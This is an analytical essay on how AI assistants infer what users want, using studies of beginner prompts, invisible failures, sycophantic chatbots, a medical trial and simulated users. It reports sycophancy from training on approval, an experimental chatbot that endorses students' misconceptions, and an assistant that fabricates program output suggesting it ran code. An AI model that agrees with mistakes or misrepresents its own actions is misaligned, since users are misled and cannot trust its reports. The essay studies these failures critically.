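A language model first learns to predict text, much of which includes beginners' muddled questions and other people's guesses at what they meant. From this text, the model learns something about how people with different goals tend to phrase things, or P(message | goal), without anyone specifying it.

Developers then train the model on ratings. Typically, raters choose the better of two answers, and the developers fit a score, r, to their choices:

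P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options, but here β describes the rater, not the user. A rater who takes a beginner's message at face value will prefer an answer to the wrong question. If most raters do this, the formula treats their preference as correct, because it allows only for random errors.

User ratings have a different weakness, because users can give a thumbs-up to an answer that misread their question if they don't notice the misreading. Training on approval can also make a model sycophantic, or too agreeable. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

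### What developers ask for

Developers' written instructions are the easiest of the three influences to inspect. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, says Claude should interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one would be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument rewritten. Claude should also consider the goal behind the request. A user who asks it to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices.

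OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its wording. If the intent is unclear, the model should give an answer that works for several interpretations or make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It should take special care if the user may have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", and lean towards asking before it does anything costly.

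The same document's default for ambiguous requests is to assume that the user has goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being" and to avoid trivial questions. In Bayesian terms, this is advice about P(goal). Ruling out strange goals helps when a beginner's request would make sense only if they wanted something bizarre. But a reasonable person can still have a false belief about how a spreadsheet works, and the assumption can be wrong for an expert with an unusual goal.

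OpenAI has revised the document several times since. The August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Both changes address false beliefs rather than execution errors such as a missing "not". The current version dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions and understand people's intentions. A new subsection covers how earlier conversations, memories and other context should inform that understanding, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

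The new wording may not change much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and considers them similar in philosophy and in practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach the model little about hard cases. A spreadsheet request that could be either an expert's unusual wish or a beginner's mistake is one such case. These documents describe the companies' aims, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always meet them.

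### Three points at which a request can fail

Suppose a user wants to clear last month's figures from row 12 but keep the empty row. They type "get rid of row 12", and the assistant deletes the row. The user didn't mention keeping the row, so the problem is missing information. If they had typed "get rid of what's in row 12, I need the space for next month" and the assistant had still deleted the row, it would have misread them. Either way, the user could look at the table, see that the rows had moved up, and ask for the row back. A user who doesn't look, or doesn't know that the rows shouldn't have moved, doesn't notice or fix the mistake.

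These explanations call for different remedies, but they are hard to tell apart from results alone. Let *r* be the probability that the first reply is right, *n* the probability that the user notices a wrong one, and *f* the probability that they then manage to fix it:

P(success) = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *n* × *f*

If *r* and *f* are both 0.7, a user who notices 80% of wrong replies succeeds 87% of the time, and one who notices 20% succeeds 74% of the time. But a user who notices 80% and writes much vaguer requests, lowering *r* to 0.41, also succeeds 74% of the time. A study that records only success rates can't distinguish a user who misses wrong replies from one who writes vague requests.

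### What beginners leave out

Programming exercises make missing information easy to detect because the researchers know exactly what the program should do. *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,749 prompts that 80 students wrote to get a code-writing model to produce 48 small programs. The students, who had completed one semester of Python, saw examples of what each program should produce, described the program in English, and could revise the description if the model's code failed. They had very mixed success.

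One theory is that beginners fail because they lack the vocabulary. They might write "list of letters" where a programmer would write "string", and the model would interpret the phrase literally. A model that better accounted for how beginners write could avoid this misreading. The other theory is that beginners don't realise how much they need to tell the model.

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether students' coding prompts failed because of poor vocabulary or missing information. They replaced the students' terms with better or worse ones and checked whether the model's code improved. They also traced how each student revised a prompt from one attempt to the next. Poor vocabulary was correlated with failure but wasn't the main cause. The better predictor of success was whether the prompt contained the necessary information. Students who were stuck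 tended to reword their prompts without adding information.

This is good evidence for the first explanation and some evidence against the second. It also shows a limit on repair, since many of these students couldn't fix the code even though they had seen it fail the tests and knew it was wrong. In the formula above, their *n* was close to 1 and their *f* was low.

The code model the students used is long out of date. A current one would probably guess some of the missing details, but it could not guess all of them. If the examples show that a function should ignore capitalization and the student doesn't mention it, a sensible reader could write a case-sensitive function.

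### Requests based on a wrong idea of the assistant

People sometimes leave information out because they think the assistant already has it. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for such beliefs in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between OpenAI's models and users who got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing what they typed. The conversations they studied date from April 2023 to May 2024, when the chatbot could produce only text and couldn't open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations.

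The researchers drew 500 conversations about Python at random and set aside 92 that turned out to be in another language or about something else. They flagged 78 of the remaining 408 and, after discussion, agreed that 50 showed a possible misconception, or about one in eight. The most common kinds were these (a conversation could show more than one):

| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations |
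|---|---|
| The assistant can read a web page or a file at a link | 20 |
| It can find errors that appear only when the code runs | 14 |
| It can work out algebra reliably | 7 |
| It can run a program and report the output | 4 |
| It remembers a separate conversation | 4 |

One user gave a link to a set of medical images and asked for a program to detect fractures in them. This request seems complete to someone who thinks the assistant can open the link. The assistant couldn't open it and didn't know how the files were organised, but it wrote a program anyway. Another user asked it to redo the answer to "the previous programming problem you solved", but it had no record of that problem.

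The assistant sometimes encouraged these beliefs. In one conversation it printed made-up program output that nobody had requested, from which a user would reasonably conclude that it had run the code. Participants at a workshop of about 45 software researchers, held before the study, told similar stories. In one, an assistant told a user that a task would take several weeks, and the user came back weeks later to ask how it was going.

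It is hard to tell from a message what a user believes. "Remove all errors from this program" may come from someone who thinks the assistant can test the code, or from someone who knows it can't but has found that the phrase gets better results. Users also try things out to see what happens. Three of the researchers, who had not helped choose the 50 conversations, independently labelled a sample of them, and their agreement with the original labels was only modest (0.43 to 0.50 on a scale where 0.8 counts as strong). O'Brien and colleagues therefore describe what they counted as possible misconceptions and don't claim to know which are most common. They also don't compare beginners with experts, because WildChat's users are anonymous.

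Most of the missing features have since become common. Current assistants can usually read a page when a user pastes a link to it. The problem remains, though, because an assistant's abilities still depend on the product, the settings and sometimes the subscription, while the chat box looks much the same. The researchers recommend showing on the screen, outside the conversation, which commonly expected features are missing, because a model may describe its own abilities incorrectly.

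The study supports the first explanation, with the information missing because of a false belief. The assistant also failed in the fracture case. A link that it can't open is a strong hint about what the user believes, and it ignored that hint. The coding agents that Ruan and colleagues studied had the same weakness.

### Failures that nobody mentions

In *A paradox of AI fluency*, the largest study of how skill affects results, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sampled about 27,000 English-language conversations from a later version of WildChat, 1,000 for each month from May 2023 to July 2025. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to place each user at one of four levels of fluency, meaning skill at working with AI, and to rate the difficulty of the task from 1 to 5. They used three newer models to check for signs of failure and took the final decision from one of them, Claude Opus 4.6.

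A failure is visible if the user signals it, for example by objecting. It is invisible if the conversation seems to end well although the user did not get what they needed. One type of invisible failure is the "silent mismatch", in which the assistant pursues a different goal from the user's, but its answer is plausible enough that neither side mentions the mismatch. Another is the "walkaway", in which the user leaves without a solution but does not complain.

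Potts and Sudhof's main analysis covers 20,969 conversations. It excludes two unusual groups that would have distorted the results. One came from a recipe for image prompts that went viral in 2023, and the other apparently came from a bot in a gaming chat. The first three rows of the table give their figures for the least and most fluent users. The last three rows are calculated from those figures, assuming that failures labelled neither visible nor invisible were a mixture of the two.

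| | Least fluent | Most fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 12% | 59% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 85.6% | 22.1% |
| All conversations with a visible failure only | 3% | 38% |
| All conversations with an invisible failure only | 21% | 14% |
| All conversations with any invisible failure | 21% | 26% |

The 85.6% and 22.1% figures are shares of failures, and the most fluent users had far more failures. As a share of all conversations, purely invisible failures are only about one and a half times as common among the least fluent users as among the most fluent. If mixed cases count too, invisible failures are slightly more common among the most fluent. The two groups differ most in visible failures, which the least fluent users hardly ever have.

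Part of the reason is that fluent users attempt harder tasks, with an average difficulty of 3.1, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent. Potts and Sudhof controlled for task difficulty and conversation length, and found that fluency was associated with more success (p < 0.01). But conversations are often long because something went wrong and the user kept trying, so controlling for length removes some of what the comparison is meant to measure.

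The method is also somewhat circular. The labelling model rated fluency from the same conversation that other models checked for failures. One of the main signs of fluency was that the user kept refining the answer, and the strongest sign of low fluency was passive acceptance. A user who objects to a bad answer is therefore more likely to be rated fluent, and the objection also makes the failure visible, so some link between fluency and visible failures was bound to appear.

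The labelling models, much like the assistant, had to infer what each user wanted from what the user typed. They could read the whole conversation, which helps when the user corrects the assistant. But when a beginner types one vague line, gets a plausible answer and leaves, the conversation contains almost no evidence of whether the answer was what the beginner wanted. Many of those conversations may have failed without being labelled as failures, so the true failure rate for the least fluent users could be well above 24%.

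With these reservations, the study supports the third explanation. Less fluent users rarely challenge an answer, and an assistant can't detect a misreading that the user doesn't point out. However, Potts and Sudhof associate the least fluent group most with the walkaway, a type of invisible failure in which the user leaves in silence, and that user may have noticed that the answer was useless. The most fluent users stood out for partial recoveries, in which they got some of what they wanted after a clear failure.

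The results apply to skill with AI. Potts and Sudhof did not measure users' knowledge of the subject, and they cite studies in which workers with less experience in their field gained more from AI than experts did. A teenager who argues with a chatbot about homework would rank higher on this scale than a doctor who accepts whatever it produces. The newest model in the data is GPT-4.1-mini, from 2025. Better models should fail less on simple requests, though better-written wrong answers may be harder to notice.

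### Assistants that agree with the mistake

An assistant can recognise a user's false belief and still not correct it. Bo and colleagues tested the effect of this on 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had to improve two programs, one that trained a model to predict people's incomes and another that trained a model to predict wine quality. The researchers had planted four conceptual errors in each program, such as leaving extreme values in the data.

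Each student used a different chatbot for each program. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either answered, a separate language model that had the solutions read the student's message and listed any misconceptions in it. The agreeable chatbot went along with those misconceptions, and the other corrected them. When a message contained no misconception, the researchers wanted the two to behave alike.

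Students did significantly worse on the task with the agreeable chatbot and corrected fewer of their false beliefs. They relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of their interactions with it, compared with 3% for the other chatbot. Yet they rated the two as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and in interviews 71% reported no difference between them.

This is the clearest evidence for the third explanation, because the design rules out the other two. Both chatbots received the same account of what the student had wrong, so neither lacked information or misread the message. The students couldn't tell good advice from bad, presumably because that required knowledge they lacked. The result is also a reason for caution about training on users' ratings, since the chatbots' advice differed greatly in quality and the ratings didn't reflect it.

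The size of the effect won't carry over to ordinary assistants. The researchers built the agreeable chatbot to go along with mistakes as much as possible, and the corrective one got help from a model that had the answers. They also encouraged students to state their beliefs, which gave the agreeable chatbot more to agree with. The study included no experts, so it can't show that novices are harmed more than others, although someone with fewer misconceptions would give such a chatbot fewer mistakes to agree with.

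More encouragingly, GPT-4.1 tended to correct the misconceptions without being told to once the separate model had listed them. Ruan and colleagues' instruction to infer the user's beliefs had a similar benefit. Perhaps assistants often fail to correct people because nothing prompts them to infer what the person believes.

### A medical trial that shows all three

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger experiment at Oxford. They gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten, and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some people worked with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

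When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The transcripts help to explain where the models' knowledge went:

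- **Missing information.** In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message gave only some of the symptoms. People had the full description in front of them but didn't know which details mattered.
- **Misreading.** Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.
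- **Failure to notice.** The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of conversations or more, about twice as often as people included one in their final answers. The right answer was often on the screen, mixed in with wrong ones, and people passed over it.

The last of these seems to account for a large part of the loss. Even if every first message had been complete, people would still have had to choose among the model's suggestions, which depends more on medical knowledge than on skill with AI. The trial didn't include doctors as users, so it can't show how much of the loss a skilled person would have avoided. People were also acting out a written case, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or pay closer attention to the answer.

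All three models date from 2024. Current models have more medical knowledge and may be better at drawing out details. But the models in the trial could already name a relevant condition almost every time, so more medical knowledge would have closed little of the gap.

### Whether clarifying questions help

If a request lacks information, the natural remedy is to ask for it. In the Oxford trial, seven of the 16 people whose first message was incomplete mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. So questions can work, although the other nine never supplied the rest. Cao and Huang's questions tested what users knew rather than finding out what they wanted.

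Whether a question is worth asking also depends on how well the user can answer it. The earlier rule compared the expected loss from a guess, (1 − *p*) × *L*, with the cost of asking, *c*, as if every answer were correct. If the answer points to the right goal only with probability *a*, the assistant should ask when

*c* + (1 − *a*) × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *L*

which is the same as *a* − *p* > *c*/*L*. The answer has to be better than the guess by enough to pay for the interruption.

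With the same penalties as before (10 for a wrong action and 1 for a question) and two equally likely goals, guessing has an expected loss of 5. Suppose a beginner who confuses the two row commands answers "Do you want to delete the row?" correctly only 55% of the time. Asking then has an expected loss of 5.5, which is worse than guessing. If the assistant instead asks whether the rows below should move up, and the beginner answers correctly 95% of the time, the expected loss falls to 1.5. An expert could answer either question.

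This suggests that novices need questions more than experts do, but that only the right questions help them. The students in *Substance Beats Style* needed someone to ask what should happen to capital letters. If asked only for more detail, they would probably have just reworded their prompts again.

Asking questions helps less if either of the other two explanations is right. An assistant that misreads a request usually doesn't detect the mistake, so it doesn't ask. And a user who accepts answers without checking them may accept a proposed interpretation just as readily. OpenAI similarly warns in its 2025 Model Spec that too many requests for confirmation could teach users to approve everything automatically.

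Some evidence suggests that more conversation can burden users. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) watched 31 people try simple tasks with Operator and Manus, AI agents that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Participants could generally complete the tasks and were impressed with the agents. But the agents produced an overwhelming amount of communication, some of it presumably meant to keep the user informed. They also didn't adapt to different ways of working and were poor at recognizing their own limits. Both products date from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

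None of these studies compares the same assistant with and without clarifying questions for novices and experts, so the case for asking rests mostly on reasoning and a few transcripts. Potts and Sudhof recommend designing products that encourage people to engage with answers, even if it leaves them somewhat less satisfied in the moment. Their findings make this plausible, but they didn't test it either. The students in Bo and colleagues' study were also thoroughly engaged in their task and still missed the bad advice.

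A reversible action is a better safeguard than a question when the user may neither answer well nor notice a mistake. In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails. The preferred response is to offer to archive them instead, so that the user can get back anything they turn out to need.

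## Testing an assistant on users of different skill

Archiving emails instead of deleting them limits the damage when an assistant misreads a user, but a developer still needs to know how often this happens and to which users. To measure that, the tester has to know what each user wanted, which a log of clicks or messages doesn't record.

### Finding out what the user wanted

The most direct way to test an assistant is to assign users a goal. A tester could give people a table and a picture of how it should look afterwards, with row 12 empty and the rows below it unmoved. A picture is better than an instruction to "clear the row", which would tell beginners the name of the command. Assigning goals also lets beginners and experts attempt the same tasks, whereas experts tend to choose harder ones on their own.

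But people don't always adopt the goal they are given. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) gave people in four countries written shopping tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests. The researchers judged the user mainly responsible for 62.2% of a sample of 45 failed conversations, and put this down to ambiguity, misunderstandings and users only partly following the instructions. If someone misreads the task and asks for the wrong exchange, an agent that makes that exchange has inferred their intent correctly, but the test records a failure. Asking participants to describe the goal in their own words before they start would catch some of these cases.

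Automatic scoring can also be wrong about whether the user got what they wanted. τ-bench scores a conversation by comparing the shop's or airline's final records with a single expected result. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people carried out τ-bench's 165 tasks and were then asked how it had gone. Of the conversations that the automatic score marked as failures, people considered 70.6% to be successes. Of those it marked as successes, they considered 33% to be failures or only partial successes.

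Interviews let the tester study people's own goals, but the questions have to be about the outcome rather than the user's satisfaction. The students in Bo and colleagues' experiment rated a chatbot that endorsed their mistakes as highly as one that corrected them, so a satisfied user may not have noticed the problem. An interviewer could show the table before and after the change and ask whether the rows below should have moved up. People may also adjust their account of what they wanted to fit what they got, so it is safer to record the intended outcome before the assistant acts.

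The easiest method is to infer intent from later corrections, such as when a user restores a deleted row and clears its cells. But it counts only the misreadings that users notice and correct, and novices correct the assistant less. Suppose an assistant misreads 10% of requests from the users most fluent with AI and 30% from the least fluent, and the misreadings become visible at the rates in Potts and Sudhof's fluency study, 59% and 12%. The log will contain corrections to 5.9% of the most fluent users' requests and 3.6% of the least fluent users'. The assistant will seem to understand the least fluent users better, although it misreads them three times as often.

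Better models may not solve the problem of invisible failures. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) replaced the assistant's replies in older conversations with replies from three newer models. Failures became much rarer, but the vast majority of those that remained were still invisible.

Users of a coding agent show a similar pattern, though it is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who have used Claude Code for about ten sessions interrupt it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. But new users more often approve each action in advance, so they have less need to interrupt. Users supplied a correction or missing technical context in only 32% of interruptions. In others, the agent was slow or the user wanted to take the next step themselves.

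A developer who relies on corrections should therefore also ask a random sample of users in each skill group who made none whether the assistant misread them. If this shows that novices correct only 12% of misreadings, dividing their logged correction rate of 3.6% by 0.12 gives the true misreading rate of 30%.

### Reporting results by skill group

Suppose an assistant infers the right goal for 95% of skilled users and 60% of novices. On a test panel of 90% skilled users and 10% novices, its overall score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. If 70% of its later users are novices, the same assistant scores 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 60 = 70.5%.

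Such a panel also measures novices imprecisely. A panel of 200 people would include only 20 novices, and if each did one task, a result of 60% would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. With 100 people in each group, the margin is about 10 points for novices and 4 for skilled users. It is better to recruit equal groups, report each result separately, and then weight the results by the expected mix of users.

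An average success rate can hide differences between groups of users. Seshadri and colleagues' agent, which ran on the now outdated GPT-4o, succeeded in 45.2% of tasks with American participants overall, but in 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, education, task difficulty and experience with AI. So a low score for a group labelled "novices" might partly reflect how its members write, and a tester should check for that before attributing the score to lack of skill.

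The labels should come from a separate test, such as the tasks with known goals that researchers use to fit β. Self-ratings are a poor substitute, as *RecQuest* showed. Ratings based on the conversation being scored are also poor, because objecting to a bad answer makes a user look skilled. The tester should also state whether the labels refer to skill in the subject, with the tool or with AI.

### Whether simulated users make beginners' mistakes

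Recruiting a hundred novices for every new version of an assistant is expensive, so developers often use simulated users, which are usually language models told to play a person. A simulated novice has to make the same kinds of mistakes as real novices if developers are to use it to test intent inference.

In *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?*, Yeltekin and Bauer (2026) tested whether models can give a particular wrong answer on request. They had Claude Fable 5 write two questions, one multiple-choice and one true-or-false, for each of 30 documented misconceptions about Python. Each question is about what a short program does, and one wrong answer is what a student with the misconception would choose. For example, one program checks that a list isn't empty and that its first item is 1. If the list is empty, Python skips the second check, but a student who thinks Python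 always runs both checks would expect an error. The researchers described each misconception to 13 models and asked them to answer as if they held it. The table gives the results for eight of the models.

| Model | Chose the misconception's answer | Chose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 86.7% | 11.6% |
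| Qwen3-coder, 30 billion | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 61.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-coder, 14 billion | 55.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 38.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-coder, 7 billion | 53.4% | 33.3% |

Yeltekin and Bauer conclude that models trained for code tend to revert to correct answers. This is clear for Qwen3-coder, which started from the misconception and then switched to solving the problem. The evidence from the other pairs of models is weaker. At 14 billion parameters the difference was small, and at 7 billion the coding model was better at giving wrong answers.

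The best models could make a specific mistake when instructed to, but the study didn't compare them with real students. It also told the models which misconception to have, whereas a developer who just asks for "a beginner" relies on the model to predict what beginners get wrong and when.

A simulated user's misconception is harder to maintain through a whole conversation than in a single answer. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated primary-school pupils in which the pupil had departed from its assigned level of knowledge, usually by showing too much. The researchers then recreated some of these moments. In a subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat departed from the pupil's profile 61.7% of the time when given only the teacher's latest question, and between 70.0% and 90.0% of the time when also given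 the earlier conversation. Some increase was to be expected, because the researchers had picked moments when a simulated pupil had already departed from its profile in conversation. More reasoning didn't reliably help. With GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort made departures slightly less common for single questions but more common in conversations.

Language models playing a user show the most excess knowledge when the prompt describes only a type of person. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared language models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils on reading tests. The pupils in the comparison group answered 69% of questions correctly. Models told to answer as a typical fifth-grader, who "may not always answer correctly", scored 96% to 98%.

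Making the model answer wrongly at random brought its average down to the pupils' level, but its mistakes fell on different questions from theirs. Limiting what the model could remember worked better. The model read the text, wrote down at most four facts, and answered from those facts alone. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, this reduced the gap between the model's average score and the pupils' from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1. Yet the correlation between how hard each question was for the model and for the pupils was only 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. This is a serious weakness for intent inference, because P(action | goal) depends on which mistakes people make as well as how many.

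### Too clear and too cooperative

Simulated users also communicate in ways that make an assistant's job easier. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, the same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Simulated customers tended to give more details at once, such as names and order numbers. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and it was polite about three times as often. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users were mainly responsible for 40.0% of their failed conversations, compared with 62.2% for people. A developer who tested only with simulated users would spend too much time fixing the agent's errors and too little helping it handle users' mistakes.

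Longer projects show the same tendency. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) replayed 351 real sessions of people working with agents on things like apps, games and designs. One simulated user, based on GPT-5.6 Terra, included code in its messages 3.46 times as often as real users did. A real user complained that a gaming overlay was "just like not updating", whereas the simulated one identified a programming error and proposed the fix. Simulated users could also be too easily pleased. One asked two agents for a logo and banner and called both results "perfect", although the second agent had supplied only instructions for making the images elsewhere.

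A simulated user can disagree about as often as real people do but at the wrong moments. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back after 27.1% of both. Luna's pushback depended mostly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief that a separate model judged wrong, Luna objected 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the real users who held those beliefs. A test with Luna would therefore greatly exaggerate how often people catch an assistant that agrees with their mistakes.

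The problem varies by model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 adjusted to challenges and endorsements about as much as people did, but they pushed back far too often overall.

### Whether training or prompting helps

Instructions can improve one aspect of a simulated user and make another worse. Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on what they had learned about real customers. Some of its behaviour became more lifelike, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Huang showed Luna real replies from similar situations, which made its overall rate of pushback more realistic but not its timing. Telling Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown worked better. In that test, Luna objected to endorsements of wrong beliefs 41.3% of the time, down from 56.6% but still far more often than people do.

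Training on real conversations seems to help more with style than with mistakes. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used online maths lessons to compare small trained models with larger prompted ones. The best trained model made the same kind of reply as the real student, such as answering or asking for information, in 68% of turns, compared with 50% for GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. But when the real student made an error, the trained models reproduced it at most 8% of the time, and the ordinary prompted models at most 3%. GPT-4.1 reached 19% when the researchers first gave it a summary of the real conversation. Even a perfect simulation would score well below 100%, because nobody could predict every slip a student will make, but these models would still be poor stand-ins for particular students.

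A model trained to play users in one setting may also do badly in another. According to *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), the trained simulator UserLM-8b gave a more realistic estimate of an assistant's performance in coding and maths conversations than assistants prompted to play users did. On τ-bench, however, it scored 62.0 for similarity to people, below the best general-purpose model's 76.0, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. MIMESIS-9B, the only simulator trained to play users among the six that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared, scored lowest overall.

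Even a high realism score needs checking. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues gave simulated users ten kinds of defect, such as forgetting the user's requirements. Three existing evaluation methods detected only five or six, and their combined scores favoured simulated users told to approve broken work. The researchers' own method detected all ten, but they had also designed the defects.

Simulated users are still useful for comparing many versions of an assistant quickly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend doing that first, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the conclusions hold. For intent inference, those people need to include novices. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) lists eight ways to compare simulated and real users. Three matter most here: what they know, what errors they make when writing, and how they react to the assistant's replies.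 Each skill level should be compared separately, since a simulator could match experts well and novices badly.

### Overriding users and carrying out their mistakes

An assistant can misjudge an odd action either by overriding a user who meant it or by carrying out a user's mistake. A single accuracy figure combines these two kinds of error.

Suppose a developer tests two assistants on 1,000 "Delete row" clicks by novices, of which 800 are intended and 200 are mistakes. Assistant A follows every click. Assistant B clears the cells when it infers that the click was a mistake. It catches 150 of the 200 mistakes but overrides 150 of the intended clicks, so both assistants are 80% accurate. The table adds a skilled group that makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000 clicks, on the assumption that B catches the same share of mistakes and overrides the same share of intended clicks.

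| Users | Assistant | Intended clicks overridden | Mistakes carried out | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | A | 0 of 800 | 200 of 200 | 80% |
| Novices | B | 150 of 800 | 50 of 200 | 80% |
| Skilled | A | 0 of 980 | 20 of 20 | 98% |
| Skilled | B | 184 of 980 | 5 of 20 | 81% |

Which assistant is better for novices depends on how harmful each error is. An unwanted empty row is easy to see and delete, whereas a missing row may go unnoticed. If a mistaken deletion has a weight of 10 and an override a weight of 1, A's errors total 2,000 and B's total 650. But if users would quickly undo a mistaken deletion and an override would disrupt their work, the weights could be reversed, and A would be much better. For skilled users, B is worse even with the first set of weights, at 234 against 200, because they make so few mistakes for it to catch.

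Two error rates also help a developer tell whether a new version of an assistant infers users' goals better or only has a different threshold for intervening. An assistant that needs less evidence before it intervenes will catch more mistakes but also override more people. If a new version lowers one rate and raises the other, the developer may only have changed the threshold. If it lowers both without asking more questions, it has become better at telling mistakes from unusual goals. The number of questions matters because an assistant that asked after every click could bring both rates close to zero but would be unbearable to use.

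Measuring both rates requires a test that includes both kinds of user, which Ruan and colleagues' test of coding agents did not. This is simple when the tester assigns the goals. The tester asks some people to remove a row and others to empty one, then compares what the assistant does when people from each group click "Delete row".

### A checklist for testers

- Show participants the outcome to reach without naming the command, and have them describe it before they start.
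- When people bring their own goals, record the intended outcome before the assistant acts, and question some of the users who never complained.
- Measure skill with a separate test, recruit groups of equal size, and report each group's results before any average.
- Compare simulated novices with real ones, including which mistakes they make and whether they object to wrong answers.
- Include people who meant the odd action as well as people who did it by mistake.
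- For each group, report how often the assistant overrode an intended action, how often it carried out a mistake, and how many questions it asked.
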